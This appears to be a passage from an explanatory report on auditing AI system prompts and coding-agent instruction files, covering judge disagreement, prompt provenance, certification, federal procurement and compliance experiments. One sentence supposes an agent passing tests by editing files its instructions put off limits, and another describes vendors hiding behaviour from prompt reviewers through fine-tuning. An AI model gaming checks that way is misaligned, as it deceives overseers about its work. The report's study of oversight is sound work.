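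Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the rules rather than mistakes. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 passed the answer because it contained no false statement, but Claude's evaluation counted the omission of two established theories as a failure of factual accuracy. In another case, the model explained how banks assess loans. Claude passed the answer as educational, while o3's evaluation faulted it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice.

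Using a judge model to decide whether an answer complied limits checkability, because the result depends on the judge. For the same 5,000 answers, the violation rate is 35.5% with one judge and 48.1% with another. A company that switched judges between two audits could report an improvement of almost 13 percentage points without changing its product.

A majority vote produces a single verdict, but choosing a different voting rule can change the results a great deal. Among the requests where the OpenAI models' answers differed most, all five models failed on 9.7% by majority vote, and on 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough. Even a unanimous verdict can be wrong, since all three judges might misread a rule in the same way. Disagreement still helps whoever maintains the text find the passages that need a definition or another example.

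Zhang and colleagues designed the requests behind these figures to be hard, so everyday conversations would probably cause fewer disputes. The judges were also models from 2025, and newer ones may agree more often. Zhang and colleagues caution that training data and other causes may explain part of the difference in the models' behaviour. The rules were also broad principles, whereas the refund agent's €200 limit would leave judges much less room to disagree. Adherence audits separately measure how often models follow such specifications.

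### Proving which text was running

The three judges all had the same text, but the parties to a dispute about a product may first have to establish what its prompt was on the day in question.

An audit usually starts with the file's version history. Programmers keep instruction files in a system that records the date and author of every change and the lines added and removed. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues used these histories to measure how quickly the text changes. Between 59% and 67% of the files, depending on the tool, had changed more than once. The median time between changes was about a day for `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` and about three days for GitHub Copilot's files, so an audit can be out of date within a week. Of 100 changes the researchers read, 92 added, altered or deleted instructions. Additions were much more common than deletions, so files tend to accumulate rules.

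Histories differ in how much they show. In Shanto and colleagues' data, 40.4% of the files had only one recorded change, and the typical file had a single author. A shop whose prompt has one author and one recorded version can't learn from the history why the refund limit is €200, or whether anyone else approved it. *Position: Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) proposes that public bodies address this by keeping their prompts in a shared, versioned repository, with information about each prompt's origin and a log of the moderators' decisions. The pilot used 443 prompts written by people in a large North American city.

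However, a version history only describes files in storage, and a vendor may publish one file and run another. An auditor would have to establish three separate facts to show that a published prompt is the one in use.

First, the published text must match the stored file. A hash can prove this, as in McMillan's experiment. A vendor can also publish the hash while keeping the prompt secret. If there is a dispute later, the vendor shows the prompt to an auditor, who recomputes the hash. A match proves that the vendor already had exactly this text when it published the hash.

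Second, the software must have sent that file to the model, which only a log of the requests can show. A single hash of the whole input can't verify this, because even a different date or customer name changes the hash. The vendor would need to hash the fixed parts separately and record which of them went into each conversation.

Third, the log must be accurate. If only the vendor keeps it, the auditor still has to trust the vendor. She could have someone independent record the requests as they enter the model, or extract the prompt from the live product and compare it with the published one. Extraction is less reliable because a model may leave out the same passage every time it repeats its instructions.

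Such records also help the vendor. When someone made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025, the company had to identify the change before it could reverse it.

### Certifying a prompt

Lin and colleagues want independent auditors to review system prompts before products go into use. A developer would submit its prompt in confidence, and the auditors would assess it against common criteria for manipulation, conflicts of interest, safety and fairness. A prompt that met the standard could receive a certificate. If a prompt failed, the developer would get a detailed report and advice on how to fix it. To protect the developer's secrets, users and regulators would see whether a product was certified but would not see the prompt.

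A month later, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, argued against relying on prompts in this way. They were responding to US proposals for a regulator of advanced AI models and don't mention AISPA, but their objection also applies to Lin and colleagues' plan. They write that reviewing wording may lead to "the certification of intent rather than performance". A vendor can submit excellent instructions that its model doesn't follow, and a reviewer who reads only the text won't notice.

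Neumann and colleagues also expect some vendors to cheat. A vendor could write its prompt to please the regulator and produce different behaviour by other means, such as fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model. Suppose the shop trains its refund agent on old conversations in which employees talked customers out of refunds. The prompt could still tell the agent to treat customers fairly, and a certificate for the prompt would be accurate, but it would not cover what the agent learned from those conversations.

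Neumann and colleagues agree that prompts are worth documenting, because they show what developers intended and how the instructions changed. They ask for versions, change logs, the reasons for changes, deployment settings and the names of those who approved them. They also want tests showing which behaviour a prompt produces and how reliably, with new tests after every update. Lin and colleagues' proposal does not rule out any of this. The two sides still disagree about whether a prompt should earn a certificate before anyone has tested the product.

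On that point Neumann and colleagues have the better argument, because bad instructions are stronger evidence than good ones. If a prompt orders the model never to admit that it is an AI, the developer should have to explain why, even if the model sometimes disobeys. An order to be truthful is easy to write and proves very little. A text review can therefore give good grounds for refusing a certificate, but only weak grounds for granting one.

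Reading a prompt can reveal behaviour that testing alone would miss. Suppose the shop's prompt contained the line "If a customer mentions a lawyer, stop replying". Testers who never mentioned a lawyer could run a thousand conversations without triggering it, but a reader would find it within minutes and could tell them what to try. This is a reason to review the text before testing.

A certificate would also have to name the exact version of the prompt and of the model. Neumann and colleagues point out that the same instruction can have different effects on different models, even within one family. If the shop moved its agent to a newer model and kept the certified prompt, the earlier test results would be only weak evidence of how the agent now behaves.

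### What federal buyers ask vendors to disclose

US procurement rules already call for both kinds of evidence, though not in every purchase. Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 set two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order (Federal Register, 2025) lets vendors meet the transparency part of the second principle by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents, so they can comply without disclosing the prompt.

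The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies in December. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, set two levels of disclosure. Agencies must always ask the vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and benchmark scores
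- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

System prompts belong to the second level, which an agency may add if it needs more assurance for its planned use. At that level, it can ask for the prompts that tell the model how to respond, particularly where reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. It can also ask for any system prompts that a reseller has added, and for the methods and results of the vendor's bias evaluations. An agency that asks only for the minimum may receive neither the system prompt nor the bias evaluations. Agencies should make the disclosure requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

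The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, contains a standard clause that lets the department ask any covered vendor about its system prompts. The clause also requires the vendor to test for bias, confirm every year that the system still complies, and provide tools for logging and auditing conversations. Some of the bias tests use pairs of prompts that differ only in a detail, such as the political party they mention.

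The clause has gaps on the points that matter for provenance. The vendor must provide "information sufficient to describe" its system prompts. A summary might meet that requirement, so the department may never see the wording. Vendors must also give advance notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies or content moderation. System prompts aren't named in that list, so a vendor could argue that a new prompt needs no notice as long as its safety policies stay the same.

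It is also doubtful whether the two principles can be checked. Neumann and colleagues ask whether truth-seeking means citing sources, separating fact from opinion, rejecting false premises or presenting contested evidence. Vought's memorandum sets no pass mark for either principle. Prompt pairs provide part of a test for neutrality, but somebody must still choose the pairs and decide how much two answers may differ. The Department of Energy's clause refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", so it is unclear who writes the tests.

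Zhang and colleagues ran into the same problem with the Model Spec's requirement of an objective point of view. When a user asked about charging different prices in rich and poor regions, one OpenAI model's answer emphasized social equity and another's emphasized the market. The researchers counted both answers as violations and noted that a truly neutral position may not exist on such a question.

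The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has been drafting its own contract clause. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), from February, would allow GSA to test systems itself, including for ideological neutrality, according to a summary by the consultancy BDO, *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001*. By June, GSA was seeking comments on a revised version, which exempts trade secrets from the vendor's duty to supply documentation, according to an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). If the final clause has both provisions and a vendor treats its system prompt as a trade secret, GSA could be testing a system without having read its instructions.

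## Experiments that vary role detail and instruction files

A buyer who obtains a vendor's system prompt still has to find out how it affects the model's behavior. Experimenters do this by running the same tasks with different versions of the prompt and comparing the results.

More detail in a specification can have three effects that are easy to confuse. It may change the agent's behaviour, make repeated runs of the same case end the same way more often, or make the agent easier to check by giving the auditor a definite rule to compare with the trace. An auditor can judge whether the agent is easier to check from the rule and the available records, but someone has to run the agent to learn whether its behaviour changed or became more consistent.

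### Expert roles and irrelevant details

Many prompt writers open with a line such as "You are an expert in mathematics", hoping for better answers. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps on nine open-weight models. The models answered 21,575 questions with known answers, grouped into 27 tasks, without a persona and then as increasingly specialised experts, for example in history, ancient history or Minoan civilisation.

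Depending on the model and the kind of expert, accuracy improved or showed no significant change on 78% to 100% of the tasks. Llama-3.1-70B did best, improving on 37% of the tasks and getting worse on none when its role was a moderately specific expert. Gemma-2-27B, in the role of the most specific kind of expert, got worse on 22% of the tasks, twice as many as it improved on. A more specific role therefore does not reliably improve accuracy, even when the speciality fits the question.

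Irrelevant details also affected accuracy. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues told the models that their name was Gustavo or Yumi, or that their favourite colour was green, accuracy sometimes fell, in one case by almost 30 percentage points. That figure exaggerates the typical effect because it comes from the worst of twelve names or six colours. Still, for each of the nine models, an irrelevant detail significantly reduced accuracy on some tasks. If the shop renamed Marta, no rule in its prompt would change and a reviewer would probably approve the edit, but the shop would have reason to test the agent again.

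The study also measured whether a model's accuracy matched the expertise its persona implied. A model with the persona of a graduate should do better than one with the persona of someone who left school at eleven, and a specialist in the task's field should do better than a specialist in another field. Accuracy sometimes followed this order, but on many tasks the effect was inconsistent or negligible. The study did not measure consistency between runs, because it used a setting that makes a model give the same answer to the same prompt every time.

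*What Would GPT Click* (2026) compared specific and vague personas for models standing in for a website's test users. Personas modelled on the real participants predicted people's first clicks no better than nondescript ones did. The study tested how well models imitate people rather than how well they follow a role, so it bears only loosely on agents.

### What a role does to other instructions

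People mostly assign roles for open-ended work, which has no answer key. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, therefore took tasks from real chatbot conversations in which a user had assigned the model a role. They wrote each task with and without the role, and added the same mechanical constraints to both versions, such as a word limit, a forbidden keyword or a fixed closing phrase. A program checked the constraints, and a judge model scored the rest against a checklist.

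Most of the eight models answered with more expert depth when given the role. Depth scores rose by 18 to 20 points on a 100-point scale for the four Qwen models and by about 8 for GPT-5.4, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3. Compliance with the constraints fell in every model, by 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 30 for Llama 3.3.

One of the paper's examples suggests a reason. The task is to write a short hospital guideline on heart failure, without commas and with a title in a set format. When given the role of a cardiologist, the model wrote a more expert guideline but broke the constraints. Perhaps the role led it to follow the conventions of the profession, whose guidelines normally use commas. The example also contains an invented reference, and Ji and colleagues conclude that roles encourage unsupported specifics. Their evidence for that is much weaker, since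 the score for avoiding such specifics changed by less than 2.5 points in every model and rose slightly in two.

The role made the models break the rules more often, but it did not make the rules any harder to check, since the constraints and the checking program were identical in both versions. If the shop adds the €200 rule to a prompt like Marta's, an auditor could check the rule as easily as in the operational role, but the agent might follow it less often. However, Ji and colleagues tested only formatting constraints, and they compared prompts with a role to prompts without one. Their results don't show whether a plain job title would lead to fewer violations than a full biography, or whether a role would also make models break a limit on the agent's authority more often.

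### How explicit a procedure should be

Jin varied the precision of the instructions in the FASTRIC experiment. The procedure was a small one. A maths tutor lets a kindergarten child choose easy or hard problems, asks one question, marks the answer, and asks whether the child wants more of the same or a change of level. Jin wrote it out four times:

- Level 1 tells the tutor to ask a question and then offer "MORE" or "CHANGE".
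- Level 2 adds numbered steps and the exact words for marking an answer.
- Level 3 puts easy and hard problems into separate blocks and states when to jump between them.
- Level 4 adds instructions to wait, the word "MUST", and a list of critical rules, including one on invalid commands.

Three models each ran the procedure with a scripted child 20 times per level, for 240 runs in total. The script has 21 turns. A run ends at the tutor's first mistake, and its score is the share of turns completed before that, so a first mistake at turn 11 gives a score of 10/21, or 0.48. The table gives the average score, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

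| Version of the prompt | DeepSeek-V3.2 | ChatGPT-5 | Phi4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.67 (0.16) | 0.46 (0.06) | 0.59 (0.16) |
| Level 2 | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.63 (0.23) | 0.32 (0.27) |
| Level 3 | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.90 (0.16) | 0.52 (0.28) |
| Level 4 | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.39 (0.26) | 0.75 (0.36) |

For DeepSeek, the numbered steps of level 2 were enough, and further detail changed nothing. Phi4, by far the smallest of the three models, had its best average at level 4, but its runs also varied most there. ChatGPT-5 was most consistent at level 1, where it did badly. Its average there was 0.46 with little spread, which suggests that most runs stopped at about the same turn.

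According to Jin, ChatGPT-5 rejected the child's "more" at level 4 because the prompt had the word in capitals. The child first types "more" at turn 6, so a run that fails on it scores 6/21, or 0.29. Three perfect runs and seventeen that stopped at that point would produce exactly the published average and spread, so this error may explain the model's whole drop at level 4.

It is debatable whether refusing a lowercase "more" is a violation. The level 4 prompt tells the tutor to ask again after any command other than "MORE" or "CHANGE", and a tutor that refuses "more" follows that instruction literally. Jin counts it as a mistake because the procedure called for the next question. The extra rule was meant to clarify how to handle unclear commands, but it left unclear whether capitalization matters.

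Jin scored all four levels against the same full procedure, but the level 1 prompt never tells the tutor to mark the answer. The scripted child also gives an unclear reply, such as "yes", which only the level 4 prompt covers. Low scores at the lower levels therefore reflect both failures to follow the prompt and instructions missing from it.

Jin concludes that the best level of explicitness depends on the model. One toy procedure and three models are weak evidence for a general law, as Jin partly concedes, but they are enough to refute the assumption that a more explicit prompt always increases compliance. ChatGPT-5 scored worst on Level 4, which is the easiest version to check because it fixes the exact wording of the tutor's question.

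### One trivial rule in 1,650 coding sessions

Instruction files tend to grow, and programmers worry that an agent might not follow a rule because the file is long, the rule is in the middle, or another rule contradicts it. McMillan tested these worries in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The rule was deliberately trivial. Every function (a self-contained block of code) that the agent wrote or changed had to begin with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. After each session, a script checked every new or changed function for the comment, 16,050 in all. In sessions without an instruction file, the agents added it to none of 1,669 functions.

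McMillan started with a single 250-line file that had the rule at the top, then varied four features. The contradiction test always used a second file, with the rule in the middle or at the end of the main file.

| Feature | Versions | Functions with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | top, a quarter down, middle, three quarters down, end | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
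| Number of files | one, two, four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in `AGENTS.md` | absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of the four features had a detectable effect. For length and contradiction, McMillan also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. They favour "no effect" by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradiction. This is evidence that the effects are absent rather than merely undetected, although it covers only files of up to 500 lines and one form of contradiction.

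The evidence on position and on the number of files is weaker. The largest differences in the table (top against end, and one file against four) are about 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, so the true difference could be close to 12 points. This doesn't support McMillan's statement that the design rules out effects larger than about 6 points. Putting an important rule at the top of the file does no harm, and the experiment doesn't show that it is useless.

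In the contradiction test, `AGENTS.md` prohibited comments of this kind inside functions, but the agent used the marker as often as before. Each marker therefore complied with `CLAUDE.md` and violated `AGENTS.md`.

The most striking result for an auditor is that about a third of the functions overall lacked the marker, even though the rule was clear, a script could check it, and following it took one line of text. Even when the agent explicitly mentioned the rule, as it did in 112 of 1,150 sessions, 28% of the functions in those sessions lacked the marker.

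Compliance depended much more on the task than on the layout of the file. It was 45.1% when the agent rebuilt an existing sidebar and 71.3% when it wrote a new analytics page. It also depended on the model. With identical files, compliance was 54.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 67.7% for Sonnet, although Opus was the more capable model. The newer Opus 4.7 reached 82.0% when it produced code, but it ran on another version of Claude Code with different reasoning settings, so McMillan doesn't attribute the improvement to the model.

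### How compliance changed within a session

The largest effect occurred within sessions, where the odds that the agent added the marker fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function it wrote (odds ratio 0.944).

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If the agent adds the marker with a probability of 80%, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Each additional function multiplies the odds by 0.944. After one function, they are 4 × 0.944 = 3.78 to 1, so the probability falls only to 79.1%. After ten, they are 4 × 0.944¹⁰ = 2.25 to 1, or 69%, and after twenty, they are 1.26 to 1, or 56%.

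The decline wasn't steady, although this calculation treats it that way, and the 5.6% is an average over tasks that behaved quite differently. When the agent added a login system, compliance fell early in the session and later recovered, leaving no overall trend. The odds ratio per function was 0.955 for the sidebar and 0.831 for the analytics page. At the analytics page's rate, compliance that started at 80% would fall to 39% after ten functions.

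About two thirds of the sessions had at least one omission, and in half of those the first came by the fourth function. The agent still marked 55% of the functions after the first omission, so it had not simply forgotten the rule. Compliance also varied with the kind of code. On the analytics page, it fell in component files from 98% among a session's first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth on, but stayed high in files that define pages and layouts. Because agents write different kinds of code early and late in a session, McMillan could not separate the effect of lateness from that of the kind of code.

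McMillan also noticed the decline only while exploring the data, without having planned to test for it. Searching a large dataset usually turns up some accidental patterns, but this one is far too strong statistically to be noise in these sessions, and the trend had the same direction in a second codebase and with Opus 4.6. It is not known whether the decline would appear with other tasks or coding agents, and McMillan asks for an independent replication.

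### Instruction files and finished tasks

Most programmers write instruction files to get better code, and compliance is only a means to that. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured whether the files help agents complete tasks. They gave four coding agents 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark built from popular Python projects, and 138 from CtxBench, a new benchmark built from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had added instruction files. An agent succeeded if its code passed all the tests for the task.

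On CtxBench, each agent worked without a file, with a model-generated file, and with the developers' file. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with a simple average in the last row.

| Model | No file | Machine-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
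| Average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

Machine-written files lowered the average here by about 2 points (p = 0.37), and developers' files raised it by 2.4 points (p = 0.21). On SWE-bench Lite, machine-written files lowered the average by half a point (p = 0.87). Chance could easily explain all three changes. Only the gap between the two kinds of file is statistically significant (p = 0.038). Gloaguen and colleagues put this gap at 7%, which must be a relative figure, because the averages differ by 4.2 points.

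Summaries of *Evaluating AGENTS.md* disagree, partly because the paper was revised. One version of its abstract reports that the files tend "to reduce task success rates", while another reports no improvement. InfoQ (2026) gave an average loss of 3% for machine-written files and an average gain of 4% for developer-written ones. Both numbers are smaller in the revised paper, and neither differs significantly from zero. It is therefore not fair to summarize the paper as finding that instruction files make agents worse, especially since the average for developer-written files was a gain.

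Machine-written files raised the cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CtxBench, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%. Agents given a file ran more tests and searched and read more of the project. The files may have helped little because they repeated the projects' other documentation. When the researchers deleted that documentation, machine-written files raised the success rate by 2.7% on average.

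Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller test with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 17 tasks from three projects, of which Claude Code attempted 15. The agents had no instruction file, the complete file in every prompt, or a set of topic files to open when needed. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times under each condition, for 288 runs in total. Claude Code succeeded in 24, 25 and 25 of 45 attempts under the three conditions, in that order, and Codex succeeded in 30, 29 and 27 of 51.

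These results don't rule out a useful effect. Khatri calculates that a study of this size would detect a 30-point difference only 57% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. Most tasks were either so easy that the agent always solved them or so hard that it never did, and no file could have changed the results on those. Khatri's analysis of the near misses is more informative. The agents had typically chosen a poor design or wired up the code incorrectly, and general guidance on the project would not have prevented that.

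Khatri suggests that earlier studies disagreed because a task that is borderline for one agent is trivial or hopeless for another. This explanation is plausible, since six of the 15 shared tasks were borderline for only one of the two agents. However, it fits the study by Gloaguen and colleagues poorly, because Khatri describes that as a study of Claude agents, but three of its four models came from other companies.

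### Passing the tests and following the rules

Task success and compliance can change independently. The tests in these benchmarks check only how the finished code behaves, so they don't detect a missing `// @tracked` comment or the use of a forbidden tool along the way. In the shop, an agent that refunds the clearance lamp within a minute satisfies the customer and closes the case but breaks the policy.

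McMillan looked for a link between the number of markers and passing the project's tests in the same sessions. After adjusting for differences between tasks, sessions with more markers were no more likely to pass. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest link in either direction, but there is little reason to expect one, because the markers are comments and don't affect how a program runs.

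The other two studies found changes in how the agents worked without a reliable change in how often they succeeded. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They infer that agents follow their files well, which sounds much more favourable than McMillan's 68%. But the average doesn't show in what share of tasks the agents followed the file. An agent that used uv five times in one task and never in the next two would average about 1.7 uses per task, despite ignoring the file in two tasks out of three.

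In one of Khatri's projects, the instruction file includes a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code started the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the file, 2.44 times with the file in every prompt, and 1.67 times with the topic files. Khatri noticed this pattern after the experiment, in a handful of tasks, and it could be due to chance. If it is real, the file saved the developers time, but a study that counted only solved tasks would have shown no benefit.

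A company therefore can't tell from a high success rate whether an agent follows its rules. An agent can even succeed because it broke a rule, for example if the quickest way to pass a test is to edit a file that the instructions put off limits. An instruction file that doesn't change the success rate may also still be worth having for its rules.

### Demanding and safety-relevant rules

McMillan chose the marker because it was easy to measure, which makes it unlike most rules that anyone would audit for safety. It applies to every function, so the agent never has to judge whether it is relevant. Following it takes almost no effort and doesn't interfere with the task. The shop's €200 rule applies to only some refunds, requires the agent to add up earlier payments, and delays a refund that a customer is pressing for. McMillan leaves open whether the findings for the marker apply to harder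 rules, such as one against changing a database's structure without updating the script that converts existing data.

The rate for other rules could be higher or lower than 68%. Harder rules give a model more ways to fail, but a model may also follow a rule about money more reliably than one about a comment. The experiment provides no evidence for either possibility. It also didn't vary the wording of the rule, and each session consisted of a single user request. A real session can last for hours, during which the software may summarise the conversation several times. Observational studies of agents' commits in real projects address some of these gaps.

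Rates of this kind are also weak evidence about rare and serious breaches. A programmer can add a missing comment the next day, but even one serious breach, such as deleting a customer database, may be irreparable. Showing that breaches are rare takes a great many trials. In one set of 50 sessions without an instruction file, McMillan found no marker in 524 functions, yet that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 0.73%. Similarly, if the shop tested 524 large refunds and found that the agent had obtained approval every time, the agent could still be skipping approval as often as once in 137 cases. At that rate, a shop with a thousand such refunds a month would pay out about seven without approval.

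That estimate also depends on the test cases resembling real ones. Nobody in these coding experiments tried to talk the agent out of its instructions, but a customer who wants a €260 refund has good reason to.

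## Whether coding agents' commits follow their instruction files

McMillan tested one artificial rule in sessions set up for the purpose. Real instruction files contain thousands of different rules that programmers wrote for agents to follow. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared such rules with the agents' later work by linking 621 versions of instruction files to 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes to a project's files, each with a short message about them) in 268 public repositories.

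### The agents and the dates

Voria and colleagues took the commits, made by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, from AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project). They give no dates for the commits, but the edition of AIDev they cite begins on 1 January 2025 for Copilot, 24 February for Claude Code and 16 May for Codex, and ends on 22 June 2025 (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*). A later edition ends on 1 August 2025 (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026, *AIDev*). In either case, the results are for agents that were more than a year old when the study appeared.

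AIDev identifies an agent's work by signs such as a bot account, a branch name that begins with `codex/`, or a line naming Claude as co-author. Voria and colleagues kept only commits with strong signs of this kind, but these may still include some human work. Copilot opens pull requests through its own bot account, but Codex and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them, as *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains. A developer could have corrected Claude's code by hand before committing it, and the commit would still name Claude as co-author.

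Voria and colleagues matched each commit with the version of the instruction file that was in the repository at the time, though the agent may not have loaded it.

### From 14,902 instructions to 2,053

Most of the instructions were never tested. A small language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, extracted candidate instructions from the files and sorted them by criteria that the researchers had developed by hand on 15 files.

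| Stage | Instructions left | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate instructions | 14,902 | 100% |
| Explicit | 10,324 | 69.3% |
| Also actionable | 8,726 | 58.6% |
| Also observable | 6,552 | 44.0% |
| With an accepted checking script | 4,123 | 27.7% |
| Tested on at least one commit | 2,053 | 13.8% |

An *explicit* instruction is one that the file states directly. If a file contains only a code sample whose functions all have short names, a programmer may infer a preference for short names, but the file doesn't state that rule. An *actionable* instruction also describes something concrete that the agent can do. "Performance matters a great deal to this team" is explicit but doesn't name an action.

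An instruction is *observable* if a reader can tell from the commit alone whether the agent followed it. Voria and colleagues give "run the linter" as an example of an instruction that is not observable. A linter checks code for style errors and likely mistakes. If the code is already clean, the files are identical whether or not the agent runs the linter. Applying this criterion cut the instructions on building and running the software by about three quarters, from 767 to 189, but cut those on how to write the code by only an eighth.

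The study therefore provides little evidence about workflow rules, which programmers use constantly. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found such rules in 85.4% of repositories, and the most common specific subject was checking the work before declaring it finished. An auditor would need the trace to check most workflow rules. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, examined traces as well as finished work, and about half of the violations they found occurred before the agent prepared its final commit.

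Even the figure of 6,552 is too high. One of the researchers checked 84 of the files by hand and agreed with 85.0% of the model's decisions on observability. In over 90% of the disagreements about observability or inclusion, the model had included an instruction it should have excluded. By the researcher's count, only 27.7% of the instructions in these files met all three criteria, compared with 44.0% in the full set. Roughly a third of the supposedly observable instructions may therefore not be observable.

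The last loss in the table depends on which files the commits changed, not on how the rules were phrased. A naming rule for Python code can't be tested on a commit that changes only a configuration file, and for 2,070 of the accepted scripts, no commit contained a suitable type of file. Instructions on configuration and environment were among the easiest to turn into scripts, with a success rate of 75.6%, but only 36.8% of those scripts were ever used because agents seldom changed the relevant files.

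### How the scripts were written and accepted

Checking 6,552 instructions by hand on thousands of commits would take far too long, so Voria and colleagues had a second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, write a short program for each instruction. The procedure had four steps:

1. The model received a description of what compliance would look like in the changed files. For a rule that method names must be in camelCase, such as `totalPrice`, the description was that every method name added or modified in the commit matches that pattern.
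2. It wrote ten candidate scripts and ten tests, all separately. Each test was a pair of invented commits, one that followed the instruction and one that broke it.
3. The researchers ran every script on every test, for 100 combinations per instruction.
4. They accepted the best script if it passed at least two tests and at least one other script agreed with it on 60% or more of the tests it had passed.

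This is a low bar, since a script could fail eight of its ten tests and still be accepted. Voria and colleagues first tried requiring exact agreement between scripts, but in a pilot almost no instruction ended up with an accepted script. Some failures may be due to errors in the test, because the model can also misread an instruction when it writes the test. If it misreads the instruction the same way in both the script and the test, a wrong script will pass.

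For 2,429 instructions, no script met the requirements. In 1,392 of them, the best script passed fewer than two tests, and in 997 it passed enough tests but no other script agreed with it. The remaining 40 had too few working scripts to compare.

One reviewer then compared 94 of the accepted scripts with their instructions and judged 67 (71.3%) faithful. Given the sample size, the true share could be from about 61% to 80%. The most common mistake was to treat an example as the rule. Suppose the instruction is to name each test file after the module it tests, "for example `test_parser.py`". A script that checks for `test_parser.py` will fail an agent that correctly writes `test_invoice.py` for the invoice module.

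Dang and colleagues got better results with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, which wrote 823 checkers for the contribution rules of 12 Python projects. Each checker had to handle one case that followed the rule, one that broke it and one to which the rule didn't apply. Two experienced engineers reviewed 150 of the checkers and accepted 87.2%. The stricter procedure or easier rules may have contributed to the improvement along with the model. Even with a frontier model and a careful procedure, about one in eight of the reviewed checkers was wrong.

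### How often the agents complied

The scripts produced 18,594 verdicts, each on one instruction and one commit. For every instruction, Voria and colleagues calculated the share of applicable commits that followed it. The average over all 2,053 instructions was 59.8%, but few instructions were anywhere near the average:

- Agents followed 1,116 instructions (54.4%) in every applicable commit.
- They followed 766 (37.3%) in none.
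- Only 171 (8.3%) were in between.

Part of this split is due to thin evidence. Half of the instructions had three applicable commits or fewer, and 540 had exactly one, so their rate could only be 0% or 100%. Voria and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 819 instructions that had at least five, and 86.2% of these were still either always or never followed. Chance can't explain a share that high, because if every instruction had the same 60% probability of being followed in each commit, independently of the other commits, only 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵ = 9% of instructions with five commits would be always or never followed.

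Voria and colleagues describe compliance as all-or-nothing, with agents following a given rule almost always or almost never. They warn that a reviewer who spot-checks a few rules may pick only ones that agents always follow and miss the rest. But the checking scripts could produce much of the same pattern. A script that requires `test_parser.py` fails nearly every commit, and one that can't detect violations passes every commit, whatever the agent does.

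The scripts also examine whole files, because they don't receive a list of changed lines. If a file already contained a badly named method, every later commit that touches the file without renaming the method counts as a violation, even if the agent named all of its own methods correctly. The split therefore shows that verdicts differ sharply between instructions, but it is much weaker evidence that agents' obedience differs sharply too.

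A single pass-or-fail result per commit also doesn't show partial compliance. A script that required every marker would have failed about two thirds of McMillan's sessions, and a script that accepted any marker would have passed every session with only one.

Newer agents still break many of a project's written rules. Dang and colleagues tested recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna from July 2026, on 500 programming tasks, and the agents violated 43.1% of the applicable rules. This figure isn't comparable to the 40% implied by Voria and colleagues' average, because Dang and colleagues mostly tested rules from the projects' documentation, which the agents had to look up for themselves.

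### Differences between agents and kinds of instruction

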